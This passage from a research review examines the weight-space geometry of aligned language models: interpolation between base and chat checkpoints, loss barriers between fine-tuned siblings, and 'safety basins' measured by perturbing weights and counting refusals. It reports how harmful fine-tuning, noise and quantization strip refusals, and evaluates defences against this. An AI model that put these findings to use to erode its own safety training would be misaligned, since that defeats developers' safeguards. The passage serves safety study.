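Their method addresses a doubt about whether mixed models can be trained further. Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick had found that the gains from averaging separately trained copies disappeared with more training. Ramé and colleagues took the mixture with a 0.3 share of the merged model, began new reinforcement learning runs from it, and repeated the cycle. The score in side-by-side comparisons with the chat model Mixtral, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, rose from 0.13 after one cycle to 0.18 after three, and then stopped improving.

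Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found the same with supervised training in *Task Vector Descent*. They trained a 3B Qwen2.5 chat model on four kinds of puzzle in alternating stretches of 32 examples. After each stretch, they kept only a fraction of the displacement and continued from there. Keeping 40% of the displacement instead of all of it raised the average gain over the original model from 30.4 to 41.5 percentage points, counting a puzzle as solved if any of four attempts was right. A point partway along a displacement can therefore be a better starting point for further training than its end.

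### Going past the aligned model

The line can also continue beyond λ = 1. Zheng and colleagues took twelve open chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, subtracted the supervised checkpoint from each, and added between 10% and 50% of the difference on top of the aligned weights:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the supervised model and α the extra fraction, so the new model sits at λ = 1 + α. α was chosen for each model using an outside reward model, with no further training. All twelve models improved on both chat benchmarks. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark used in the table above, rose by between 0.9 and 10.1 percentage points, with the largest rise taking InternLM2-20B from 36.1% to 46.2%. Mixtures between the two checkpoints usually earned rewards between those of the endpoints.

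In these results, the preference score rises from the supervised model to the aligned one and keeps rising for some way past it. That doesn't fit the idea that an aligned model sits at the bottom of its own basin. Training stopped before these models reached the highest score in that direction, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this was due to a noisy reward signal and the penalty that keeps the outputs close to the supervised model's.

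They tested the idea by training one 7B model on different shares of the same preference data. The supervised model they started from had an AlpacaEval win rate of 8.7%, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Share of preference data | After training | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

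Extrapolating from the model trained on 20% of the data produced a model that outperformed the fully trained one, so the direction found in that short training run stayed useful well beyond the point where training stopped. But extrapolation can also amplify bad habits. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even a small extra step made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to treat length as a sign of quality.

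One pair in the same paper starts at a true base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and extrapolating past its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues think this stage of training doesn't aim at human preference, so its direction is the wrong one to extend. Supervised training may also come closer to the minimum of its own loss, so that going further would overshoot. Neither explanation implies a barrier between the two models, since the experiment tested points beyond the instruction-tuned one. But the result is a reason not to assume that the route from base model to supervised model looks like the route from supervised model to aligned model.

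Reinforcement learning for reasoning gives similar results over short runs. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B, a chat model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Scaling up the weight change from 67 steps of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy in direct mode to as much as 0.72 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and scaling up the change from only 15 steps raised it to 0.68. The original model already reached 0.74 when it reasoned first. The scaled models also began to produce the marker that closes a block of reasoning, without having opened one. The weight change therefore seems to lead towards behaviour that the original model already had, which would help explain why such a short update could be scaled up so far.

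### How much training the line can survive

The studies so far involve fairly light training. Baumann and colleagues looked for the point in training at which accuracy starts to dip along the straight line. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 99,000 worked mathematics problems and saved 15 checkpoints between step 50 and step 20,000. They tested four mixtures of the original model and each checkpoint on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy changed smoothly with λ on every line, with no pronounced dip even after 20,000 steps.

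On the lines from Qwen2.5 base models to Qwen2.5-Coder, by contrast, every mixture was worse than both endpoints, on programming and on general knowledge and reasoning. This was true at all three sizes, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers made it by training the base model on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. For the 7B pair, the base model solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems and the coding model 68.8%, but the mixture at λ = 0.4 solved only 18.2%. On the general tests, the endpoints averaged 68.8% and 65.1%, and the same mixture averaged 43.8%.

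A model can therefore leave its ancestor's basin, at least in the straight-line sense, without restarting from random weights. Common descent alone doesn't prevent a dip along the line, and the later training must also be modest in size. The coding model's extra training was about as large as Olmo 3's whole main pretraining run. Alignment training is normally far smaller, so the result doesn't suggest that ordinary chat models have left the basin. The question is open for models whose developers devote a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, because nobody in these studies found how much training it takes for the dip to appear.

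The kind of training may matter as much as the amount. When Baumann and colleagues scaled back their puzzle updates, abilities outside the current puzzle recovered substantially after supervised training but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning had done less damage, because the model learns from its own answers and so stays closer to its earlier outputs. Their longest stretches on one kind of puzzle were 1,024 batches of four prompts. If the effect holds over much longer runs, reinforcement learning might leave the pretraining loss flatter along the line than the amount of compute used would suggest.

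A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that plots both pretraining loss and alignment loss along the line from a base model to its aligned version, either for ordinary alignment training or after long reinforcement learning. The closest experiments report accuracy, reward or refusals. They make it likely that lightly trained chat models share a basin with their base models, mainly because abilities survive when the weights are mixed, but they don't show how high the barrier is in either loss.

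Such a measurement would not be hard to make with the published Olmo 3 checkpoints, by evaluating each mixture on both web text and refusals. The refusal test would have to use the same prompt format for every mixture, and preferably be repeated with other formats, because the Llama 2 experiment shows how easily a prompt template can make the base model look safe.

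## When models fine-tuned from one ancestor are separated by a barrier

Wang (2026) provides half of that missing measurement, the loss on ordinary text, in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*. Wang mixed four instruct models (Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with their base models at 11 values of λ and recorded the next-token loss on Wikipedia text. On all four lines, the loss fell steadily from the instruct model to the base model, ending 0.04 to 0.09 lower, so any barrier is no larger than that. Wang did not measure the loss on refusals.

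Two other descendants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained much longer on code and on mathematics, gave a very different result. On their lines back to the base model, the loss rose 6.7 to 7.8 above the descendant's own. This agrees with the deep dips in accuracy that Baumann and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Coder. Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary instruct model, also showed a rise of about 2.7. That is suspicious because the loss rose towards the base model, and base models usually predict Wikipedia at least as well as their chat versions. Wang describes mixing the transformer blocks, the repeated layers that hold most of a model's weights. If the other weights stayed at their fine-tuned values, the line did not end exactly at the base model, and the mismatch could account for some of the large rises.

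Most other experiments compare siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Yao and colleagues note that low-loss straight lines are usually found between models that share the early part of their training, or whose weights have been rearranged to match. Siblings share all of their ancestor's training, so the usual expectation is no barrier between them.

### Why siblings are an indirect test

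Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor can each be connected to it by a straight path of low loss, yet have a barrier between them. For example, a network might have two weights, x and y, and a loss of 16x²y², with the ancestor at (0, 0) and the fine-tuned models at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is zero along the line from the ancestor to either model, but rises to 1 halfway between the two models, at (0.5, 0.5). That midpoint combines half of each model's change from the ancestor, so the line between the models tests whether the two changes are compatible, which neither line to the ancestor does.

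The siblings in this example fail only the straight-line test for sharing a basin. They still share one if curved paths count, because the path through their ancestor has zero loss throughout. A barrier between two aligned siblings therefore doesn't prove that either has left the base model's basin.

The absence of a barrier between two fine-tuned models doesn't prove that they have stayed in their ancestor's basin. For example, two chat models trained lightly from Qwen2.5-Coder would probably have no barrier between them, even though a large one separates Qwen2.5-Coder from the Qwen2.5 base model.

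### Siblings with no barrier between them

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first, evolution strategies, uses no gradients. At each step, the researchers made 30 randomly altered copies of the weights, scored each on the task, and moved the weights towards the alterations that scored well. The second, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better ones more probable. They used each method to train the model on four tasks in sequence: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension.

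The evolved model ended at an L2 distance of 173 from the starting model, and the GRPO model at 1.84. They moved in almost perpendicular directions. Yet the three mixtures of the two models that were tested had accuracies close to or above a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies.

Hoy and colleagues explain this by treating the evolved model's displacement as mostly a random walk. A pure random walk with step size α, T steps, d weights and N altered copies has an expected squared length of α²Td/N. Their values of α = 0.00075, T = 400, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion give a length of 173, which matches their measurement. On this account, nearly all of the displacement is noise in directions that hardly affect the four tasks, and moving along the line to the GRPO model mostly removes that noise.

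Because the GRPO model is so close to the starting model, this line is also nearly the line from the evolved model back to its ancestor. But the ancestor was already an instruct model, so the result doesn't extend to the pretrained base model. The noise also did harm outside the trained tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the evolved model fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. Accuracy on four tasks can stay flat along a line while other behaviour changes greatly, and Hoy and colleagues did not test refusals.

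Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked at single behaviours, such as answering in French, in a far smaller space. They froze the model and trained only one vector per layer (about 40,000 numbers in total for a 1.5B model), which they added to the model's internal state for every input. They then mixed the vectors from two independent training runs and measured how reliably the mixtures produced the behaviour.

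In the hardest version of their test, Gröger and colleagues also trained the two runs on data from different sources. One run used the model's own answers under a system prompt that asked for the target language, and the other used machine translations of its ordinary answers. They tried this with 11 models in French, German and Spanish. In all 33 combinations, the lowest point between the two runs kept at least 86% of the endpoints' gain over the unmodified model, and the median was at least 98% in each language. Lines of the same length in random directions failed in all 33. This is expected, because a random line ends at an untrained vector, but it does show that the behaviour isn't present everywhere nearby.

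Runs that differed only in their random seed gave a similar result. Across 369 lines and ten behaviours, the lowest point between the endpoints kept a median of 100% of the gain, although for one model the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

The same experiments show that testing the path between siblings can reveal little about the path back to their ancestor. The ancestor here is the frozen model with no vector added, so halving a trained vector gives the midpoint of the line back to it. For four behaviours (French, bullet points, a pirate persona and a grumpy critic), halving the vector cut the average score from 0.434 to 0.077, less than a fifth of its original value, even though mixtures of two trained vectors kept almost all of the behaviour. None of these behaviours was refusal, and the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the full set of weights, so the numbers don't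 transfer directly to safety training.

### A reported barrier between RIFT and DPO

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six different losses on mathematics solutions written by a stronger model, and compared the resulting models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates every solution. Reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT) gives right and wrong solutions different weights. DPO learns from pairs of a right and a wrong solution.

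When they repeated the supervised run with another seed, they found no barrier, as Gröger and colleagues did. The cosine similarity between the two updates ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, but the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher.

The line from the RIFT model to the DPO model looked quite different. The RIFT model's loss was 2.25, and Nikolich and colleagues report that the loss then went from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 in the second half of the line. They call this a sharp, non-monotonic barrier. But 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself, and these four numbers only ever go up. Suppose the last three belong to λ = 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

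| λ | Loss | Constant-rate value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (RIFT) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 5.45 |
| 0.75 | 7.06 | 7.04 |
| 1 (DPO) | 8.64 | 8.64 |

B_lin is then 0.02, practically zero. B_mean is about 3.2, but that is exactly half the gap between the endpoints. If the 7.06 value came earlier on the line, B_lin would be larger, though the loss would still not exceed the DPO model's. The endpoint losses are also far too unequal for Theus and colleagues' definition. Nikolich and colleagues describe another steady rise, from 2.06 for the SFT model to 4.93 for a model trained with an offline form of GRPO, as "one basin". The RIFT-to-DPO rise is steeper and more than twice as large, but the reported values don't show a different kind of curve.

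The way they measured loss makes a barrier even less convincing. They used the probability each model assigned to the correct final answer immediately after the question, before any working, with a lower probability giving a higher loss. A model that normally reasons at length assigns little probability to an immediate answer, however good it is at mathematics. The DPO model's correct solutions to competition problems had a median length of 5,100 characters, against 1,100 for the comparison model. The DPO model was the endpoint with the worst loss, yet it solved 93.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the other five models solved 87% to 88%.

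A simpler explanation for the rise is that the line from RIFT to DPO may be little more than the line from RIFT back to their ancestor, the original instruct model, along which the habit of working through a problem before answering returns. The DPO update was about 13 times shorter than the others, partly because DPO used a learning rate ten times lower, so the DPO model sits close to the instruct model, which solved 94% of the same problems. Measuring the instruct model's loss on bare answers would test this explanation.

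Nikolich and colleagues conclude that interpolation destroys the solution, even after accounting for length, but the losses alone can't establish that. Establishing it would require having the interpolated models write full answers and grading them as right or wrong. If their accuracy fell below that of both endpoints, that would be a real barrier.

### Barriers that grow with training

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, varied the length of training instead of its objective. They started from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights and trained five LoRA specialists from each, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They found the number of steps at which each specialist did best on held-out data, then saved checkpoints at between a quarter and five times that number.

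The average barrier between pairs of specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best duration. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that LoRA keeps the specialists in the original model's basin. They tested only one LoRA rank and no full fine-tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of fairly short training.

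If the loss is in nats per token, a barrier of 0.35 is not negligible, because the typical probability of the correct token is about 30% lower. But the barrier is measured as B_mean, and overtrained specialists tend to get worse at each other's subjects, so a widening gap between the endpoint losses may account for part of the barrier's growth. Averaging over all pairs could also hide a higher barrier for pairs that include the safety specialist.

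Refusals were much more fragile than the low average barrier would have led us to expect. When Kozodoi and colleagues averaged all five 4B specialists, each trained for its best duration, the merged model refused 25.5% of a set of harmful requests. When the specialists were trained for five times as long, the merged model refused 6%. Some dilution is expected, because an equal average gives the safety specialist only a fifth of the weight. But with specialists trained for three times the best duration, plain averaging reached 17%, while TIES, a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts of sign before merging, reached 68.5%. The specialists evidently still contained most of what was needed for refusal.

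### Separate basins from a change of seed

The clearest barriers between sibling models come from much older and smaller language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, a 2018 model, fine-tuned to classify text. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on the same data, differing only in the random seed.

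Some of these models tended to take a shortcut and accept any second sentence made of the same words as the first, so they would accept "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the cat was scared by the dog". Juneja and colleagues used a special test set to pick out the five models that relied on this shortcut least and the five that did so most. Lines between models in the same group had little or no barrier, but on lines between the groups, the loss on ordinary test examples rose in the middle. Models also clustered this way on a duplicate-question task and a grammar task.

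Juneja and colleagues clustered the models by the largest value of B_lin on any stretch of the line between two models, which also detects a bump that a dip elsewhere on the line would mask. A model's cluster predicted its reliance on the shortcut much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. But the distance between the models' weights gave similar clusters, so the barrier may not have added much information beyond distance.

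Further training didn't reliably move models out of the shortcut group. On the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary drifted towards the better group, while those deep inside either group became more firmly part of it. This is some evidence that a basin can hold a model in place. But this training used the same task and data as before, whereas fine-tuning an aligned model usually changes the data and therefore the loss.

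These experiments also differ from alignment training in their starting weights. Each BERT copy began with a new, randomly initialised output layer, so the copies did not start with exactly the same weights. Chat training normally keeps the output layer from pretraining. Barriers that depend on a random new layer might therefore not appear between aligned models trained from the same base model.

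### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turned this kind of finding into a general thesis. They define a model's mechanisms by the changes to its inputs that don't raise its loss. If putting a new background behind an object doesn't raise the loss, for example, the model is invariant to that change. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same changes, out of a set the researchers specify.

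Lubana and colleagues' main conjecture is that two models with low loss on the same data must be mechanistically dissimilar if a loss barrier lies on the straight line between their weights. A barrier counts only if reordering the neurons of one network to match the other doesn't remove it. They prove the conjecture for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. For deeper networks they rely on experiments, and they cite the BERT results as further support.

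In those experiments, an image classifier learned to look for a small box added to its training pictures at a position that gave away the correct class. After fine-tuning on pictures without boxes at small and medium learning rates, the network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

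In one experiment, the shortcut largely survived fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on pictures of which 60% contained the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean pictures at a medium learning rate. Afterwards, the network classified 75.7% of clean pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When the researchers replaced the object but left the box in place, the network still gave the class that the box indicated 83.4% of the time. To remove such shortcuts, they then designed a training method that deliberately creates a barrier.

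Alignment training might change a base model's visible behaviour but leave the old mechanism in place, as fine-tuning on clean pictures did to the network. The conjecture supports only the inference that if a base model and its aligned version both have low loss on some data, but are separated by a barrier in that loss that no reordering of neurons removes, then they rely on different mechanisms for that data. This could apply to next-token loss on ordinary text, but not to the loss on refusals, which is high for the base model.

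Two models can have no barrier between them and still use different mechanisms. Suppose a model has to predict y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always equal y in the training data. One model uses only x₁ and another uses only x₂. Every mixture of the two predicts (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂, which equals y, so the loss is zero along the whole line. But scrambling x₂ would ruin the second model's predictions without affecting the first's. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models allow such cases, though they expect them to be rare in deep networks trained in the usual way.

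Their own warning relies on this converse: they say ordinary fine-tuning may leave a bad mechanism in place because it leaves the model connected to the original. The warning accurately summarizes the box experiments, where they checked the mechanism directly, but it doesn't follow from the conjecture. Similarly, Wang's flat lines from base to instruct models don't show that the base model's mechanisms survive unchanged under the refusals. To test that, researchers would need to change one feature of a harmful request at a time, much as the box was moved, and compare how the base and aligned models respond.

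## How far an aligned model can be moved before it stops being safe

Interpolation covers only the models that lie between two checkpoints. Researchers also move an aligned model's weights in directions that don't lead to another trained model, and check how far they can move them before the model stops refusing harmful requests.

### Random steps and the safety basin

Peng and colleagues begin by drawing a random number for every weight from a bell-shaped distribution. Together the numbers form a direction, d, with one part for each layer of the network. They then rescale each part to the same length as that layer's own weights:

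d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖

The altered model has weights θ + αd̂. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by 10% of its own length. Scaling d̂ to each layer's length makes different models comparable. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave a network's outputs unchanged, but noise of a fixed size would then disturb the two layers very differently.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, varying α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step they gave the model the same 80 AdvBench requests they had used on the line from Llama 2 to its chat version, and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

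All four models kept refusing harmful requests as long as their weights stayed within a neighbourhood of the original values. Beyond that neighbourhood, the attack success rate jumped almost like a step function. The width and depth of this safety basin differed between models, and Llama-2-13B-chat's was wider than the 7B version's. Peng and colleagues found a similar shape when they used a second set of harmful requests, and when they judged the answers with a safety classifier instead of the phrase detector.

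Llama-2-7B-chat's safety collapsed while the model was still fluent. It predicted ordinary text well until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. But at α = −0.25 it complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, and it also solved a simple arithmetic problem. At α = 0.25 it refused the virus request but responded that the arithmetic problem was unclear. At both ends of the α range it produced gibberish.

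The safety basin also depends on the prompt and the set of requests, not just the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise the basin with VISAGE, an average safety margin that they propose as a predictor of fine-tuning risk. It is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over the random steps. For an older Mistral 7B model with the same weights, the margin was 74 with the default system prompt and 21 without it.

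On other sets of harmful requests, safety can decline without first staying flat. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added increasing noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on one such set, HarmBench. The attack success rate, measured as the share of answers that didn't open with a refusal, rose from 13.3% to 16.3%, 21.7% and 28.3%. The model already failed to refuse some of these requests before any noise was added, so it was probably close to failing on others. AdvBench, where its original attack success rate is below 1%, may have few borderline requests that a small change to the weights could affect.

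### Separate basins for separate abilities

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, measuring general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K and coding with HumanEval, as well as safety with AdvBench. They added noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight and did not rescale it by layer, so their basin widths can't be compared directly with those of Peng and colleagues.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge score stayed at 0.76 and the mathematics score at 0.84 up to noise of 0.0015. The coding score began at 0.88, fell to 0.80 at noise of 0.003 and 0.45 at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Qwen and Llama, but much narrower in Mistral.

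Chen and colleagues interpret this as a nested structure in which pretraining creates a broad basin of basic capability and later training creates nearby basins for safety, mathematics and coding. But they ran these benchmarks only on instruct models, because base models can't hold a conversation. The broad basin is therefore the range over which an instruct model keeps its MMLU score, and they infer that it comes from pretraining. They do have some direct evidence for this, though, from a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, whose tolerance of noise grew gradually during pretraining.

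Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B showed hardly any flat region, while the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Peng and colleagues saw the same trend in Llama 2 with their layer-by-layer scaling, so the choice of scaling is unlikely to fully explain the trend.

A few random directions might not represent a space of seven billion dimensions, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the AdvBench score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. At 0.02, the share was more than 65%.

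The noise scale in this result is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper the coding score is already zero at 0.006, and the safety basin has a width of 0.003. The percentages also describe only random directions, so the test can't detect a direction too rare to appear in 100,000 draws, however harmful it is.

### A flat score over a smooth loss

The basins appeared when Chen and colleagues scored each answer as a success or a failure. When they used a benchmark based on the probabilities of the answers, the same model's landscape was smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge. This fits the earlier point that a pass-or-fail threshold can hide a gradual fall in the probability of refusing.

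Chen and colleagues reply that thresholds are not the whole explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of it the same harmful request, always taking the most probable next token. The noise changed the wording from copy to copy, but every copy still refused, which they call semantic stability.

This shows that the models in the flat region don't all give identical answers, but it is weaker evidence against a threshold on the decision to refuse. The five noisy answers printed in the paper all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differ only after that. The tokens in that opening may have stayed much more probable than the alternatives while later, less certain choices changed. Measuring the probability of the opening as the noise grows would help separate the two explanations.

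A smooth loss can also give a very different impression of how much fine-tuning has changed a model. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along directions chosen using gradients. Fine-tuning on Dolly changed the loss's curvature pattern by only 1.46% on harmful content, compared with 20.37% on general instructions. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety largely intact. However, their measure is based on correlation, so it ignores a uniform rise or fall in the loss, even though such a shift could push many answers across a threshold.

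### The worst direction and the directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues call the landscape along random directions the "most-case" landscape, because nearly all directions look alike. They also used gradients to search for the worst case, the direction that damages the scores most, with the same length as a random one. All the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted along that direction.

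To see where fine-tuning lies between these extremes, they took the displacement produced by each of three kinds of training, stretched it to the length of a random direction, and moved Qwen2.5-7B along it:

- The direction towards Qwen's own long-context version, which they treat as training on data similar to the original, looked much like a random one.
- The direction from one pass over Alpaca had a narrower and sharper basin.
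- Along the direction from ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

They found a similar contrast between two coding datasets. Earlier work had shown that training an aligned model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Qwen2.5-7B stayed safe over a much shorter range along the gradient from the flawed code than along the gradient from sound code. Its MMLU score held up over a similar range in both cases, so moving a model's weights in a given direction can weaken its refusals without harming its knowledge.

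Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and projected the checkpoints onto the line from the original model to the final one. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point, until it left the safety basin. The final model's attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests was 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples to the same harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and its attack success rate was 0.2%.

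Saying that the model left the basin only restates that it stopped refusing, because the basin is the set of weights at which the model refuses. The mixed data worked because its safe examples trained the model to keep refusing, so the fine-tuning loss itself penalised leaving the basin.

The distances that Chen and colleagues measured are more revealing. The moves in this table all start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

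| Move | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the basin width, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To the long-context version | 152 |
| To the base model | 26 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |

A model can be closer to the aligned model than the basin's radius of 251 and still be outside its safety basin. The base model is only about a tenth of that distance away, so it ought to be as safe as the instruct model if every model within the radius were safe. Chen and colleagues did not test the base model's refusals, but the Llama 2 base model was far less safe than its chat version. The run on harmful examples covered less than a three-thousandth of the radius. There are evidently unsafe models within the radius that random steps almost never reach.

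This gap fits Springer and colleagues' argument that random steps mostly miss the few directions that safety depends on. If a thousand directions out of seven billion were equally sharp and the rest were flat, then near a point where the gradient is zero, a random step would have to be about 2,600 times as long as a step in a sharp direction to do the same damage.

### A region that is longer than it is wide

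The random test treats all directions alike, but alignment training may have made one direction different from the others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the aligned model could move in each of two directions and stay acceptably safe. One direction was along the line from the base model to the aligned model, and the other was the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the aligned model.

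| Model | Base-to-aligned direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the region a narrow safety basin because it extends much further along one direction than along the other. Their measure takes the longest safe step either way along the line, so a large value could come entirely from moving away from the base model. It therefore doesn't measure how far the aligned model can move back towards its base.

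In Llama 2, the harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the line from the base model to the aligned one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, so harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply move the weights back toward the base model. Yang and colleagues find it significant that random directions had a higher similarity, 0.0085. That comparison is hard to interpret, because Peng and colleagues' formula gives a similarity of about 0.00001 for two random directions in seven billion dimensions, which means the comparison can't have treated all the weights as a single vector.

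Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a defence that penalises the part of a fine-tuning update that is perpendicular to the base-to-aligned direction. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to classify news stories on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The share of unsafe answers was 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with the penalty, while accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases. Penalising movement along that direction instead did not reduce the unsafe answers.

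That control is less informative than it looks. When an update is almost perpendicular to the line, the defence penalises nearly all of its length, while the control penalises almost none of it. The defence might therefore work largely because it keeps the whole update small. A fairer comparison would be a penalty on the update's total length, tuned to give the same accuracy.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that alignment directions are specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the directions in which alignment had changed each weight matrix most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

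The part of the update in the alignment directions improved mathematics performance more than an equally large part in random directions did, and it also made the harmful models more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the update. This lowered mathematics performance more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. They conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions.

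The two results can both be true. Yang and colleagues moved the aligned model along one line, which scales the whole alignment change up or down. Ponkshe and colleagues allowed new combinations of the many directions that make up that change, and some of those combinations produce harmful behaviour.

### What tolerance of noise implies about training

A wide safety basin is good evidence that a model will keep refusing after changes that resemble random noise, but even rounding the weights may not be such a change. Liu and colleagues found that storing the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with only four bits each raised the attack success rate from 13.3% to 22.8%. The weakest random noise they tested raised the rate only to 16.3%, even though it harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text more than the rounding did.

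Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any direction, including the worst. Let S̄(θ) be a model's average safety score, between 0 and 1, after adding noise of size σ to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

S̄(θ′) ≥ S̄(θ) − ‖θ′ − θ‖ / (√(2π) σ)

With σ = 0.003, this guarantees nothing once the distance exceeds about 0.0075, and a stronger version extends the limit only to about 0.01. The harmful run in the table of distances went seven times further than that, and the gentler Alpaca run went 25 times further. The guarantee also applies only to models with noise added to their weights, and developers normally use the weights without added noise.

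Chen and colleagues argue that a wide basin should still help, because benign fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and so should do less damage than random noise. But the basin was narrower along the Alpaca direction than along the random one, which is evidence against this as a general rule.

They also tested the idea by adding noise to the weights of the small GPT-2 model throughout pretraining, which widened its basin. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on web text like its pretraining data rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a normally trained model. The experiment supports a link between tolerance of noise and resistance to forgetting, but it measured only text prediction, in a model that had not been trained to refuse requests.

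One model in their own comparison of training methods is an exception. It was trained with random noise in its internal activations, and it tolerated weight noise better than the normally trained model, with a loss of 3.87 rather than 6.08 at noise of 0.03. This did not make it more resistant to fine-tuning on another collection of web text. When both models had moved the same distance from their starting points, its loss on the original text was 6.73, against 4.90 for the normal model.

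Fine-tuning can also reduce how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 benign Dolly examples and measured its average safety margin in 100 random directions. The margin fell from 78.5 to 57.0 when they picked the examples at random, and to 48.8 when they picked those with the largest gradients. For a fixed prompt and set of requests, training doesn't change which weights are safe, so the smaller margin means the model had moved to weights with less safe space around them. A basin measured before fine-tuning can therefore overstate how much more training the model will tolerate afterwards.

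## Whether a short displacement explains fast reversion

Three premises underlie the proposal that aligned models revert quickly because they lie close to their base models:

- Alignment training moves the weights only a short way.
- No loss barrier lies between the aligned model and the base model.
- Further training pulls the weights back towards the base model.

If all three premises hold, the base model's behaviour should return within a few training steps. The interpolation experiments make it likely that no large barrier separates lightly trained chat models from their base models, at least in the loss on ordinary text. Whether alignment's displacement counts as short depends on what we compare it with, and the evidence for a pull towards the base weights is weak. Even if all three premises are true, a short displacement doesn't guarantee fast reversion.

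### Distance, curvature and time

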